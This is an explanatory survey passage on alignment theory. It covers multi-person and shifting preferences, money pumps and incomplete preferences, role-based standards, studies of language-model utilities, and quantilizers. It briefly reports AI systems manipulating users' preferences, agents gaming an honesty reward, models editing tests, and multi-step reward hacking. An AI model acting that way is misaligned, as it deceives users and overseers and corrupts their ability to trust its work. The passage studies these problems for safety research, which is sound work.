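The simplest assistance game has one person, but a household robot may have to serve a parent who wants quiet and a teenager who wants loud music. It can't treat their instructions as evidence about a single utility function. It also can't just add up their utilities, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides no common scale. Russell lists as open problems how to combine preferences and what a machine should do about people with evil preferences.

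Preferences also change, and machines can help change them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms allow a different preference in every round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. They proved that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as real preferences often do. For example, someone whose robot has cooked every meal for a year may no longer enjoy cooking.

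A machine that maximises the satisfaction of people's preferences might change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy, which Russell says social media algorithms do to their users. His first principle doesn't specify whether the machine should serve the preferences people had before it arrived or the ones they have afterwards. A machine tied to the earlier preferences would have no reason to manipulate them, but it would keep serving tastes its owner had outgrown.

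## Objections to maximisation as the model of good behaviour

A machine in an assistance game is uncertain about what people want, but it still maximises a utility function. Some critics reject this model too. They argue that a rational agent need not maximise anything, that people's preferences are the wrong target, or that the systems developers actually train are not maximisers. Other researchers keep the written objective but look for ways to limit how hard a machine pursues it.

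### Money pumps and cyclic preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms. Philosophers often use money pumps to argue that a rational agent must satisfy them. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) starts with a professor who has three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up. A dean who charges $20 per swap can move the professor from full to assistant, to associate and back to full, collecting $60.

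This simple pump fails if the professor knows all the offers in advance. The professor can make the first swap, which leads to a contract they prefer, and then stop. Gustafsson therefore uses a different series, in which accepting any offer ends the negotiation and refusing all of them leaves the professor with the full professorship at no cost:

1. Keep the full professorship and pay $20.
2. Swap to the associate professorship for free.
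3. Swap to the assistant professorship for free.

The professor reasons backwards. At the third offer, they would take the assistant post. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. So refusing the first offer means ending up as an associate professor. The professor would rather pay $20 to be a full professor, so they pay.

### Money pumps for completeness and transitivity

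Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg, so they instead have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

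Suppose this person owns the egg and knows that four offers are coming. As before, accepting one ends the series, and refusing them all means keeping the egg for free.

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the person could choose either way, because a dollar's difference doesn't give them a preference between the egg and the album. At the third, they would accept, because refusing risks paying $1 for an album that is now free and has no advantage, since they don't prefer the egg to the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again they could choose either. At the first offer, refusing could lead to paying $2 for the egg instead of $1 and could not lead to anything they prefer, so they pay $1 to keep their own egg.

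Gustafsson then uses completeness to argue for transitivity. A coffee drinker with a sweet tooth can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, but can taste the difference between one lump and three. This person is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Small charges turn these preferences into a cycle:

- Three lumps for 2 cents is better than one lump for free.
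- One lump for free is better than two lumps for 1 cent.
- Two lumps for 1 cent is better than three lumps for 2 cents.

The money pump that worked on the professor now works on the coffee drinker, assuming that a tiny charge always breaks a tie. If it doesn't, the coffee drinker's indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and Gustafsson uses the egg-owner's money pump instead.

### Avoiding exploitation with incomplete preferences

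AI safety researchers have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they depend on assumptions that may be false, such as one about how agents with incomplete preferences choose.

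Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An egg-owner who refuses to pay $1 for the egg will then never pay $2 for it, and one who refuses the free album will never pay $1 for the album. The owner therefore ends up with either the egg or the album without paying anything. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards.

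Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He replies that the free album is gone by the fourth offer, so having refused it is a sunk cost. Only the remaining options should matter, and the owner has no preference between them. On this view, rationality can't require the owner to stick to the plan.

This may be a good reply about what rationality requires, but Thornley is concerned with how advanced machines will behave. A designer can build the policy into a machine, and the machine will then avoid the losses whether or not rationality requires the policy.

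Another possible reply is that the policy gradually fills in the gaps in the machine's preferences. A machine that turns down the egg plus a dollar in favour of the album can never afterwards choose the egg alone. To an observer, it may come to look much like a machine with complete preferences. But its original preferences didn't determine which option it would choose. Thornley's criticism also doesn't defend the professor's cyclic preferences, because the argument against them doesn't depend on completeness.

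Even if someone successfully argued for all the axioms, we would learn little about what a machine will do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function, such as one that gives inaction the highest score. They also argue that incomplete preferences could be useful. An assistant that maximises its total score, with up to 10 points for ordering groceries and up to 4 for preparing a tax return, has a reason to steer its user towards asking for groceries. If it instead had a preferential gap between futures with different sequences of requests, it would try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it got. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

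### Standards tied to social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI. People form preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them, and revise their preferences when these change. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances, as when someone stops wanting what they have never been allowed to have. A person's preferences are therefore evidence of what matters to them, but satisfying those preferences isn't always the right aim.

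Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find support for their objection in how developers train language models. People who compare answers for a reward model usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which can differ from whether they would enjoy it. Suppose most users say they would like a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers measures how much they would enjoy the model, but doesn't settle whether a company should offer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

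They propose that each AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which they sketch as follows:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the user to make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.
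- It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

Where a system affects many people, they should negotiate its standards. The usual alternative is to maximise a combination of everyone's preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result that supports this. If every person and the machine satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

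*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

But someone still has to choose the weights and find a common scale for different people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are more likely to agree on standards than on a single ranking of all outcomes.

Standards can also be easier to specify. Suppose a user is choosing between two jobs. A machine that maximises the user's preferences has to estimate which job would better satisfy those preferences, perhaps over decades. An assistant that follows a role-based standard only has to provide accurate information and leave the decision to the user.

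The instruction "don't manipulate the user" is vague. An assistant comparing two jobs may influence the user's decision without saying anything false if it describes one job's salary first and the other's long hours first. If a developer trains the assistant on people's judgements of whether it was manipulative, the assistant may learn to game those judgements, as Anthropic's agents gamed a reward for honesty.

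Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer a definitive list of standards, since they think society should decide what the standards are. Where people haven't agreed, they suggest using norms people would hypothetically agree to, but a designer would then need a model of how people would negotiate those norms. Standards also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods capture people's preferences only as they were when developers collected the data, although users and the world keep changing. Standards taught this way would have the same weakness.

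### Whether language models have utility functions

Another objection is that trained systems aren't maximisers, so theorems about maximisers reveal little about them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the main evidence against this in *Utility Engineering*. They took 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They presented the pairs in both orders and combined the answers.

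They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. A good fit means that a single scale of outcomes accounts for most of a model's choices.

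The fit improved as models became larger. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for a model that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

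That is some evidence of maximisation, but these models still named a lower-ranked option in almost 40 per cent of cases. The questions were also hypothetical, so the models gave up nothing by choosing one outcome over another.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports both sides. It repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models, using choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and topic. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, as preferences that models state consistently can fail to work as incentives.

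Other researchers have found that models' choices are less stable than a single scale would suggest. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores a model gives to each possible one-token answer as utilities. It found that choices could depend on an option's position and on the other options offered, and that these two problems tended to occur together. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure can hide the effect of position, because a model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time and so look indifferent.

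*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* still recovered meaningful attitudes to risk within these limits. It also trained an open-source model to follow a known utility function. Its method accurately recovered that function from choices the model had not seen in training, so it can detect a utility function when a model has one.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open-weight models compare every pair of items in four sets. Two sets called for factual judgements, such as about populations, and two for more subjective ones, such as which joke was funnier. The experiment controlled for the order, wording and labels of the options. The paper concludes that several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than one. A model might, for example, rank jokes sometimes by cleverness and sometimes by how many people would enjoy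 them.

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and concludes that the model's choices reveal hidden values. But the model may deny having this preference if someone asks it directly. If the two ways of asking produce different answers, the model may have no single set of values to reveal.

A scale of utilities therefore summarises many of these models' questionnaire choices well, but predicts their behaviour poorly. This weakens forecasts that treat future systems as perfect maximisers. It weakens the concern about flawed objectives much less, because language models have edited tests and copied other people's work, and that evidence doesn't depend on showing that they have utility functions.

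### Quantilizers

A designer can also limit how hard a system optimises. A satisficing system takes the first option that is good enough, but that option could be an extreme one with a harmful side effect. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random among the higher-scoring actions in a range that people already trust.

The designer supplies three things:

- a utility function, which may be flawed
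- a trusted distribution *P*, which gives the probability of each action under some acceptable way of behaving, such as what a careful person would do
- a fraction *q* between 0 and 1.

The quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their total probability under *P* reaches *q*. It then picks one at random, in proportion to its probability under *P*. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent of what the trusted person might do.

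*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition. The quantilizer takes an action *x* above the cut-off with probability

*Q*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*,

and takes an action below it with probability zero. Actions tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to *P*. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

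The safety guarantee follows from this limit. Let *h*(*x*) be the harm from action *x*, which is zero or more. Since *Q*(*x*) is never greater than *P*(*x*)/*q*,

Σ *Q*(*x*)*h*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*).

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. But with *q* = 0.01, it allows the quantilizer to do up to 100 times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution. If careful drivers cause one serious crash per million kilometres, the guarantee allows one per 10,000 kilometres.

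The earlier example of 1,000 equally likely policies shows the effect of *q*. Of these, 499 are helpful and worth 1, 500 are useless, and one is worth −10 but scores highest on the written objective.

| *q* | Chance of the harmful policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −10 |

At *q* = 0.5, the quantilizer discards the useless policies and rarely picks the harmful one. At *q* = 0.01, the harmful policy is one of only ten left, and expected harm is exactly 100 times that under the trusted distribution. At *q* = 0.001, only the top-scoring policy is left, so the quantilizer acts as a maximiser.

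### What a quantilizer costs and requires

The limit on harmful actions also applies to excellent ones. If expert Go players would choose a brilliant move once in 100,000 games, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 1,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how much a system optimises restricts all of its planning, good and bad, and would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure.

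It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. In the version it describes, training never uses outcomes beyond a short horizon, and an overseer's approval helps determine the reward. A system trained this way has less reason to take an early step whose only purpose is to make cheating possible later. Farquhar and colleagues found that the method could avoid multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, but the overseer still has to recognise which steps deserve approval.

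A quantilizer's guarantee also depends on what counts as one action. If it chooses a complete ten-step plan with *q* = 0.5, expected harm is at most twice the trusted level. If it chooses each step separately with the same *q*, the limit doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 times that level.

The designer also has to choose *q*. In the example, 0.5 is the best value in the table, but finding this out requires knowing the true values of the policies, which the designer doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a learning agent based on the same idea and leaves open when such an agent could set its own threshold.

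The hardest part may be finding a distribution to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, but the paper also raises the question of where such a heap would come from. An obvious answer is to train a model to imitate careful people, though a quantilizer can greatly amplify the model's small errors. If the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to a disastrous action that no careful person would take, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might take it once in every 100 attempts.
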